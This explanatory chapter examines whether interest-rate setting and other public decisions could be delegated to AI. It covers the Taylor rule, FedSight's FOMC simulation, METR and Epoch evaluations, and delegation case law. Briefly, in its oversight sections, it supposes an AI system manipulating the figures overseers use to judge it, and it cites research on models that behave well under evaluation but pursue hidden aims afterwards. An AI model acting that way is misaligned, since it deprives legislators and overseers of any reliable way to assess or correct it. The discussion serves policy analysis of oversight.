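In 1993 the American economist John Taylor published a formula that came close to the interest rates the Federal Reserve had actually set since 1987. If *π* is inflation and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above its normal level, the *Taylor rule* sets the interest rate *i* at

*i* = *π* + 2 + ½(*π* − 2) + ½*y*.

The first 2 is Taylor's estimate of the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the 2 in brackets is the inflation target. With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the rate is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, and spending slows.

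A binding rule of this kind would remove the temptation that causes the inflation bias. It would also make a value judgment public, because the ½ in front of *y* determines how strongly the central bank responds to a slump. A legislature could debate whether that number should be 1 instead.

No major central bank follows the Taylor rule mechanically, and Taylor did not think they should. One difficulty is that the rule relies on the output gap, which nobody can observe directly. If one economist estimates the gap at 1% and another at −2%, the rule gives interest rates of 7.5% and 6% respectively. The economist Athanasios Orphanides found that Fed officials in the 1970s thought output was much further below normal than later figures showed. He concluded that following the rule with the estimates available at the time would not have prevented that decade's inflation.

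In November 2026, Britain's Monetary Policy Committee set its interest rate at 4%, while the rule gives 6.25%, using September's inflation of 3.5% and assuming output was at its normal level. For the rule to give 4%, output would have to be 4.5% below normal. Part of the difference may come from the first 2 in the formula, since many economists think the normal interest rate has fallen since 1993. The cause of inflation matters too. If prices are rising because of a gas shortage, a higher interest rate cannot increase the supply.

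The formula also leaves out financial crises. The Fed cut rates after the stock market crash of October 1987, although neither inflation nor the output gap justified a cut. The formula can also prescribe rates so low that central banks can hardly set them. In a deep slump, with inflation at 0.5% and output 6% below normal, it gives a rate of −1.25%.

A committee that can depart from a rule for good reasons might also abuse that freedom. The Fed's reports to Congress therefore usually include the interest rates that several fixed formulas would produce. A legislator can then ask the Fed to explain why its own rate differs, which is easier than working out the right rate from scratch. Using a fixed rule as a benchmark keeps much of the rule's transparency without requiring the committee to follow it.

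### What AI does at central banks

Since late 2022, staff at the European Central Bank have used a machine learning model to help forecast inflation in the euro area. Its many decision trees each sort past months by economic conditions such as energy prices and wages. To make a forecast, the model finds the past months most like the present one and uses what happened to inflation afterwards. This produces a central forecast and a range of possible outcomes with probabilities.

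The ECB economists Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes reported in 2023 that this method was about as accurate as good conventional models and surveys of forecasters. Its central forecasts also moved closely with the ECB's. The method is therefore useful as a second opinion, but it only informs the people who set interest rates.

The Bank of Canada uses AI in a similar way. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes models that estimate current economic growth from payments data before the official figures appear, and others that search company earnings calls for signs of spare capacity. Software also files documents for the staff who settle payments. Chapman, Desai and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of the routine checking of payments data, with people handling the unusual cases at first.

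### Predicting the Federal Reserve

Some researchers have built AI systems that imitate an entire rate-setting committee. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result so far, from a simulation of the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the Fed that sets interest rates. One AI agent interprets market prices, a second drafts three policy options, and three more play committee members with different outlooks, who discuss the options and vote. All of them run on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

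The best version of FedSight matched the Fed's decisions at 15 of 16 meetings (93.75%) in 2023 and 2024. At the other meeting, it got the size of the rate change wrong by a quarter of a percentage point. The basic version matched 14 decisions (87.5%). The Fed left rates unchanged at nine of the meetings, so a program that always predicted no change would have scored 56%. With so few meetings, the best version's results are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

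The information given to the agents also helped them a lot. It included the odds of a rate change implied by financial markets two days before the meeting, and the *dot plot*, a chart of where Fed officials expect rates to go. Traders usually know what the Fed will do by then, partly because officials prefer not to surprise them. If an AI system replaced the committee, there would be no officials' forecasts, and the market odds would show only what traders expected the system to do.

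The model may also have learned some of the meetings' results in training. OpenAI says GPT-4o's original training data ends in October 2023. Six of the 16 meetings had taken place by then, including all four at which the Fed raised rates. Hou and colleagues reply that their agents reason from the information supplied for each meeting and do better than models that rely only on what they learned in training. But an agent can use both, and good reasoning in its written answer does not rule out that it had learned the result in training. Hou and colleagues also report that FedSight correctly predicted the result of every meeting in an earlier test on 2018, which was well within the training period.

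Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, set a test that was harder in some ways, using debating agents to predict the Fed's interest-rate decisions. The seven agents' views ranged from strong support for higher rates to strong support for lower ones. They received the Fed's report on local business conditions from two weeks before each meeting, along with inflation, unemployment and the last two rate decisions. The researchers left out easy cases in which the Fed had just made the same decision or was about to repeat it. The debating agents predicted better than single language models did. However, the meetings took place between 2000 and 2025, and the internet text used to train the models probably includes accounts of most of them. A cleaner test would use only meetings held after training ended.

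A perfect prediction score would not show that a system could set rates well, because the test counts the committee's own decision as the right answer. American consumer prices rose by 7.9% in the year to February 2022, yet the Fed kept rates near zero until March. A system that recommended raising rates earlier would have scored worse than one that matched every Fed decision, although many economists now think the Fed should have acted sooner.

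Comparing a committee with an AI system by the quality of their decisions can take decades when decisions are infrequent. Suppose someone could reliably score each decision as good or bad, and that the committee makes a good one 70% of the time and the AI system 80%. Showing the difference by ordinary statistical standards would take about 290 decisions from each. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so this would take about 36 years, and the AI system would have changed many times by then. By contrast, Greece's border testing system produced enough results for a meaningful comparison within months.

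### AI judgment in late 2026

AI systems have become much better at long technical tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by the *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

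AI models do less well on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, developers can train models in mathematics and coding by rewarding correct answers, but this is harder where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. Both problems arise in monetary policy, where people disagree about what a good decision was and may wait two years to see its effects.

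The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82% in November. But that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

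Designing a research project differs from setting interest rates, and a score that rises this quickly may soon be out of date. Even so, the evaluations give a legislature little reason to assume that a model that is better than economists at coding will also be better at deciding how much a weak wage figure matters.

### Which reasons for trusting experts apply to AI?

The argument from knowledge partly applies to AI systems. An AI system can read far more than a committee member, and the ECB's experience suggests that a learned model can forecast inflation about as well as established methods. But legislators can examine candidates' records in earlier jobs before appointing them to a committee, while a new version of a model has no such record, and the previous version's results may not apply to it.

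The argument that delegation helps governments keep promises applies more fully to an AI system because it does not face an election, though the same is true of the Taylor rule. Either way, the benefit depends on who can change the settings. If a finance minister can rewrite a system's instructions a month before polling day, a promise of low inflation is no safer than before. The legislature would have to make changes to the goal slow and public, while still letting someone switch off a faulty system at once.

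Rogoff proposed reducing inflation by appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. With some kinds of AI, a legislature could choose the weight on output and have developers put it in the objective function. This is an advantage over guessing from an interview how much a candidate cares about output. A language model has no single such number to set, although testers can estimate one from its recommendations.

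Career incentives and professional pride can motivate the members of an expert body but not an AI model, so any similar incentives would have to act on the model's supplier. The supplier cares about the product's reputation, but a company with millions of customers may lose little if one central bank is unhappy.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat an AI system as if it were a moral agent. Officials can blame the system, for instance, while its developers point out that the officials chose to use it. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from how people design the technology and the institution around it, and that AI does not make them inevitable.

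A government can name a person who answers for each decision, even if it has given an AI system an official title. That person also needs enough time and information to disagree with the system. Otherwise, they are only there to take the blame for decisions the system effectively makes.

### The case for delegating more

Legislatures have long delegated to bodies that know more than they do, and the law has developed ways to control such bodies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that these methods could also work for AI systems. He writes about using AI to regulate AI, but the argument applies more widely. An American agency usually knows more about its subject than Congress or the courts, and its aims may drift from those Congress set. People likewise worry that AI systems will know more than their overseers and drift from the aims they were given.

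Administrative law controls expert agencies mainly by limiting their task and regulating how they decide. Congress must give the agency a guiding principle, and courts expect clear authorisation for very important measures. The agency must consider the evidence, invite public comment and explain its decision. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is scientifically correct can still check whether the agency ignored an important study. The agency's stated reasons must also be the ones it acted on, not ones its lawyers thought of afterwards.

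Caputo suggests similar conditions for AI. A system might propose the level of risk at which an AI company must test a new model thoroughly, and a named person would accept or reject the proposal. A system could have more freedom to assign testers to possible dangers, provided it explained its choices and a person approved any large shift. Caputo would consider leaving some decisions, such as the military's use of autonomous AI, largely to people. He calls the analysis preliminary and admits that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI raises.

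He also thinks AI could be easier to supervise than people, because researchers can examine a model's internal workings and written reasoning but can't inspect an official's brain. This may become a great advantage, but the methods it depends on are still incomplete. People overseeing human agencies also have other sources of information. For example, a civil servant who knows that the published reasons are false can tell a journalist or a legislative committee.

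*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that governments need expertise to deal with complex problems, but that the more complicated their work becomes, the harder it is for outsiders to hold them to account. Procedures meant to solve this have added to the complexity. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages.

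AI might break this pattern by making complicated decisions easier to understand. A legislator's staff could ask a system which assumptions in those 200 pages mattered most and how the limit would change if one were wrong. American agencies already reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every system they use for a decision, recording its purpose, test results and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. If an update in effect changed the rule that a system applies, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. For example, a software update that made an interest rate model recommend 4.5% instead of 4% from the same data would change monetary policy.

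### Better decisions or better explanations?

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that making agencies more capable would make them better. He is replying to an essay in which Caputo predicted that bureaucracy would survive powerful AI and might grow. Broughel argues that the main problem is often officials' incentives, which better information does not change. An agency that has already made a decision could use AI to justify it more clearly and convincingly without giving the real reason.

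Broughel also thinks AI could make the information agencies receive less useful. A detailed comment on a proposed regulation used to take time and expertise, so it was some evidence that the sender had something at stake and something useful to contribute. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, officials may discount them all, and knowledgeable people will have less reason to write. Fake comments were a problem even before AI made them this easy to produce. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated.

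In his reply, printed with the essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he expects powerful AI to help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. Publishing a false justification would be riskier for an official if thousands of outsiders could easily test it against the evidence.

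That would help where the evidence is public and the overseers want to find mistakes. It would help less if a legislative majority liked the decision and did not want to question its reasoning. Broughel's preferred remedy, making agencies accountable for outcomes, is easier to apply to a central bank than to most regulators. People can compare inflation with a target whatever explanation the bank gives, but no equally simple figure shows whether a safety regulation was worth its cost.

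### When the delegate understands more than its principal

The most serious argument against delegating to very capable AI systems is that nobody may be able to supervise them. Existing delegation works because the principal can monitor the delegate, judge its results and take the power back. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this stops working if the delegate understands the principal far better than the principal understands it. He assumes a future system that greatly exceeds every human institution across a broad range of subjects and at least tries to carry out its mandate.

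Rost uses central banks to show which checks would be lost if overseers could not judge an AI system's performance. Central banks publish minutes and answer legislators' questions, and their leaders can be replaced when their terms end. These checks are partly independent, so if a bank explains itself badly, legislators may still question it closely and can refuse to reappoint its governor. All of the checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, know enough to judge the bank's performance. Without that knowledge, overseers could not learn from an AI system's published reasoning, tell a good answer from an evasive one, or know when to replace the system.

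Suppose each of three checks misses a serious mistake 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the same understanding, and overseers lack it in 20% of cases, the mistake gets through 20% of the time, and a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

Voters could judge an AI system by its results without understanding how it gets them, as patients do with surgeons. Rost accepts that a good record is the most promising basis for trusting AI in government. But judging a record requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. If an interest rate system kept inflation at 2% while unemployment rose to 9%, legislators would want to know whether a gentler policy could have achieved the same inflation rate with fewer job losses. If only the system could answer that question, they would be relying on it to assess itself.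 It might also learn to influence the figures they use to judge it.

Overseers could use AI systems of their own, as Caputo suggests. This would narrow the gap, especially if the systems came from different developers and had different weaknesses. Hong's results are a reason for caution, because the models Epoch tested ranked their own output above better work by people. Rost leaves open whether several powerful systems that check one another would avoid some of the problems he describes.

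His argument does not rule out governments' current uses of AI. Greek officials could see how many infected travellers their system found, and engineers can compare forecasts of electricity demand with meter readings. But the gap that matters is in the particular task, and it can appear long before any system exceeds people at everything. A legislature could ask whether economists who use neither the system nor its supplier's other products would notice if it performed badly for a year. If they would not, the legislature should delegate less than the system seems able to do.

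### Private suppliers and hidden aims

Using an AI model can make a central bank dependent on an outside company in a way that employing an economist usually does not. Most of the leading models belong to private companies, which can update or withdraw them, raise prices, or restrict how customers use them. Chapman and colleagues warn that changes in a model's training data make past results hard to reproduce. They recommend buying standard products for office work, but expect central banks to need their own specialists for economic analysis, because the market is too small to attract many suppliers. Central banks could share the cost of developing tools for this analysis.

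If the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England all relied on the same AI model, a flaw in it could push interest rates the wrong way in all three economies at once. Today their committees sometimes disagree, and each can learn from the others' mistakes.

Using a supplier's AI model also creates a new way around a central bank's insulation from political pressure. Nixon had to press the Fed's chair directly, but a future president might press a company that depends on government contracts, and the company could adjust the model without any public vote. The company's employees might also see a recommendation before the bank announced it, and a trader could profit greatly from knowing an interest rate decision in advance. Running a fixed copy of the model on the central bank's own computers would reduce these risks, but the bank would then need people who could maintain it.

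Outside inspection does not fully solve the problem either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessors had unusual access to Anthropic, a leading AI company, to study how much AI was speeding up its research. They could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. Still, a parliament that received a similar report about its interest rate system would have to trust the assessors on the points that mattered most.

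Nobody can directly observe what a human central banker wants either, and years of good results may reveal little about it. In Rogoff's model, two central bankers who give output different weights produce different results only when there is a supply shock, provided neither is tempted to push output above normal. After a decade without a shock, a legislature still could not tell which of the two it had appointed.

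Legislators can learn something about a candidate for central bank governor from the person's earlier votes, speeches and colleagues. An AI system might have learned an aim that differs from the one its developers intended, and researchers cannot yet reliably detect such an aim by examining its inner workings. Rost cites work on the possibility that a model could behave well during evaluation and pursue a different aim afterwards. Testers can put a system through thousands of simulated oil shocks, which they could never do with a governor, but the results are useful only if the system behaves the same way when setting real interest rates.

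## Checking that the law allows the delegation

A legislature or minister needs to check the law before writing a mandate, because even a competent delegate may have no legal right to do the job. If a court later finds the delegation unlawful, it may cancel decisions that people have already acted on. The table lists the main questions in order, with answers for British interest rates.

| Legal question | British interest rates |
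|---|---|
| Who holds the power now? | The Bank of England, under the 1998 Act |
| May the holder pass it on? | Parliament may, by statute; the Monetary Policy Committee would probably need a new statute to hand its vote to anyone else |
| How clear must the mandate be? | As clear as Parliament likes; it chose price stability, which the Treasury defines |
| How far may the law insulate the delegate? | As far as Parliament likes; it kept an emergency override for the Treasury |
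| Who answers in court? | The Bank, though judges seldom second-guess economic policy |

Britain's Parliament can delegate almost anything by passing a law. A legislature bound by a written constitution has less freedom to delegate, and ministers generally have only the powers the law gives them.

### Handing a power to an official or a computer

Courts in Britain and many other countries presume that a person given a power by statute must use it personally. Ministers could not do their jobs if courts applied this presumption strictly. In 1943 the company Carltona objected that an official, rather than the minister, had requisitioned its factory. The Court of Appeal ruled that officials may act in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

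The law is less clear on whether software may act in a minister's name, so Parliament has sometimes legislated to settle the matter. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

An Australian case shows what can happen without such a law. The tax office sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that mistakenly said a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. In 2018 two of the three judges who heard his appeal held that the letter was not a legal decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Pintarich therefore still owed the interest.

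### The American non-delegation doctrine

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the *non-delegation doctrine*, Congress may not give that power away, but it may let others work out the details if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case about tariffs, which Congress had told the president to adjust to offset differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors. The Supreme Court found this instruction clear enough.

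The Court has struck down legislation under the doctrine only in 1935, when it rejected two parts of the same New Deal statute. One of them let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries with hardly any guidance. Since then the Court has accepted very loose mandates. In 2001 it unanimously upheld the air pollution law that requires an "adequate margin of safety", a standard Tucker would consider too vague for an independent agency.

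The latest major test was *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission charges telecoms companies a levy to subsidise phone and internet services, and a private non-profit company calculates the figures used to set it. Challengers argued that Congress had given too much power to the commission, and the commission too much to the company. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It reasoned that the law limited the levy to what the subsidies required, and that the company only advised the commission, which made the decisions.

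A lower court had suspected that the commission's approval was mostly a formality. The same suspicion is likely to arise when officials approve the output of a private supplier's AI model. After this ruling, that arrangement has a fair chance of surviving in court even if the officials rarely change anything, because the majority looked mainly at who had formal power to decide. But three justices wanted a much stricter doctrine, so agencies can't count on the current one lasting.

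American courts more often restrict a delegation by reading the statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the CDC's eviction ban. In February 2026 the Court ruled, again by six to three, that an emergency law allowing the president to regulate imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. An agency that wants an AI system to make high-stakes decisions should therefore look for a law that clearly covers those decisions, rather than rely on a general power to run a programme.

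### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about whom a president may dismiss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five members with seven-year terms. A 1914 statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

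Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs deputies to use it, and that voters can hold the president responsible for those deputies only if the president can dismiss them. He added that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under about 80 statutes, and the majority counted all three activities as executive power.

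The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection on the theory that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts also rejected the idea that protection from dismissal produces government by neutral experts. In his view, it often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress, whose committees control its budget and can summon its members.

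Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She called the decision "egregiously wrong". According to the law firm Paul Weiss, she relied on the Constitution's text, earlier rulings and 140 years in which Congress and presidents had accepted such limits. She also described the majority's view as a "half-baked theory of executive power" with undefined exceptions, according to the ABA Journal.

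Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but noted that the president can now direct how agencies such as the FTC use their broad powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress had granted those powers perhaps because it expected the agencies' members to be independent. Gorsuch asked whether it would have delegated so much if it had known the president would control them. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes his preferred solution of returning legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the courts.

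His warning applies to any mandate that relies on the agency being insulated from political pressure. Five commissioners from both parties, protected from removal, used to apply the FTC's power to ban "unfair or deceptive" practices. That power means something different when commissioners can lose their jobs for displeasing the president. A legislature that is unsure whether courts will uphold such protections should write the mandate for the person who would control the agency without them.

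### Trump v. Cook

The Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. A district court ordered that Cook stay in her post while she challenged the dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift the order.

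In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the president by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts held that Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post from the president saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet these requirements. Roberts also held that courts can review the president's reasons and that the cause must be substantial, because otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates. The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or serious enough to justify removing her.

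The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors, but Justice Thomas did, so the majority answered him with historical evidence. In 1791 Congress created the First Bank of the United States, whose directors answered to private shareholders. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had warned that even a suspicion of political control could ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues a founding-era tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics.

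Only Justice Thomas thought the protection unconstitutional. He argued that the early banks, unlike the Fed, did not regulate anyone. Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to deciding so many new questions on an urgent application with few established facts. Justice Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was not at issue in the case. She also saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

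The history is more mixed than the majority's conclusion suggests. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, partly because he could not control it, and then won re-election easily. The country had no central bank for almost 80 years. Roberts blames the financial panics of that period partly on Jackson. This is a reasonable argument for an independent central bank, but it relies on results, which the majority did not let the FTC's defenders do.

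Kagan had raised a similar objection in 2025, when the Court said that its reasoning in a case about other agencies did not apply to the Fed. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quotes her view that the Fed's independence has "the same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of other agencies. Justice Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, thought that even temporary doubt about the Fed could cause turmoil in the world economy.

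### Why history may not protect a new body

The economic case for insulating a central bank is that politicians have trouble keeping promises about inflation, and people can make the same case for other agencies. But the Supreme Court protected the Fed mainly because of its history, which other agencies do not share. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era examples when it considers other officials. Members of the federal energy regulator have much the same statutory protection as FTC commissioners had, but they would struggle to find a precedent from 1791 because there were no electricity grids then. A new pandemic agency or Blinder's independent tax authority would have the same problem.

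Even the Fed's protection from dismissal does not cover whatever Congress asks it to do. In a footnote, the majority declined to approve additional regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. If Congress told the Fed to license AI companies, for example, a president could argue that the governors were not protected in that role. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that the Court also did not say whether a president can dismiss the heads of the regional Reserve Banks, who take turns voting on interest rates.

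An AI system does not hold an office, so laws that protect officials from dismissal cannot apply to it. After *Slaughter*, a president can control the system by dismissing most of the agency heads who could change or replace it. Congress could try to prevent this by requiring a new statute for every change to the system. That works for a fixed rule, such as a formula for raising pensions, because Congress has made the choice itself. No court has settled whether it would work for a learned system that exercises discretion, but such a system would be much easier to challenge in court because it would be doing executive work that no president could supervise.

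The Fed's governors can probably use an AI model for advice without legal difficulty. But *Cook* protects the governors, not the company that supplies the model. If the governors adopted the model's recommendations automatically, much of the real power over interest rates would move to people *Cook* does not protect.

### Europe's Meroni doctrine

European Union law limits the delegation of discretion more strictly than American law does. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the payments the bodies demanded. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate a wide discretion to choose between competing goals,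 because this would transfer responsibility along with the work. The delegate must also meet the same duties as the institution, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

The court relaxed the doctrine somewhat in 2014. Britain had challenged a law that gave the EU's financial markets agency emergency power to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The judges upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review each ban.

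The doctrine still affects how the EU designs its agencies. When a large bank fails, an expert body called the Single Resolution Board draws up a plan that can leave the bank's shareholders with nothing, but the plan takes effect only if the Commission endorses it. Investors in Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017, sued the board. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that they should have sued the Commission, because its endorsement gave the plan legal force. Someone who wants to challenge a decision made with an AI system may likewise have to work out which institution's approval made it binding.

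The European Central Bank has far more discretion than *Meroni* would allow an ordinary agency. The law allows this because the member states gave the bank its independence and responsibility for monetary policy in the EU treaties themselves. They would all have to agree to take either away.

Congress can now delegate wide discretion to an agency, but it is hard for it to insulate that agency from the president. EU legislators can insulate an agency, though *Meroni* limits the discretion they can give it. An AI system with a narrow, measurable task, such as Greece's border testing system, would fit *Meroni* fairly well because officials can compare its results with a clear goal. A system told to balance growth against public health would not fit, however accurate it was.

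### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. It had started as an assistant on a government website. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) reports that Rama promised to entrust it with all decisions on public tenders, which he said would make them "100 per cent corruption-free".

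The legal documents were more modest. The president's decrees made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). Diella used Rama's speaking time when it addressed parliament, and Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him as saying that the decree made Diella part of his own responsibilities.

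Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties with no basis in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. But it also stated that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court said the same about responsibility and accountability.

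The court had three grounds for rejecting the challenge, all of which concerned its own jurisdiction:

- It can review general rules, but the decrees only addressed one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures by themselves.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions, but the members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute.
- It can review whether someone is eligible to be a minister, but Diella was not a constitutional office-holder.

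The full decision appeared on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own. The court described it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. It is not a minister, nor is it a ministry, since it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

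The opposition lost the case, but the ruling contains a useful principle. If Diella cannot hold public power, a person or institution with legal capacity has to award each contract, and a company that loses a tender should be able to challenge the award. However, the court did not examine any tenders. If officials sign whatever Diella recommends, they will formally comply with the ruling, but the system will still be making the decisions.

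### A vote on a Kazakh board

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of its board "with voting rights". According to the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund gave no legal basis for giving SKAI a vote.

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only human beings to serve as directors. Unless a special provision overrides this, SKAI's vote is best understood as advice that the board records as a vote. Suppose eight human directors split evenly over an investment and SKAI supports it. The investment passes five to four if SKAI is legally a director, but otherwise the vote is tied, and anyone who loses money could ask a court to cancel the deal.

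Voting also normally comes with duties. A director who votes carelessly can lose the post and may have to pay for the damage, but SKAI has no career or money to lose. The fund's human leaders answer for its performance. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that the fund got a new head in December 2026 as Kazakhstan's president called for major reform. A board can avoid these problems and still use SKAI's analysis by asking for a written opinion before the directors vote.

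### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, adds conditions for those who already have the power to make public decisions and want to use AI, but it does not give anyone that power. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

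Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, test accuracy and security, and design the systems to keep records. People must be able to supervise the systems, disregard their output and stop them. Companies and public bodies that use the systems must assign this supervision to people with the necessary training and authority.

The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Until then, the Act does not require a grid operator to meet them. Systems already in use by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

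The Act's coverage does not match the importance of the decision. Frequency relays can disconnect a million customers, but they fall outside the Act because people wrote all of their rules. A learned model that set the relays' thresholds would probably count as high-risk. So would a new version of Greece's border testing system, since the Act's high-risk list includes assessing the health risk that a traveller poses. The list does not include AI systems that recommend interest rates.

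### What governments have said about human control

Several leaders called for human control of AI in late 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November that all nations agree that humans must always keep control of AI. When Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, it plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

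Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

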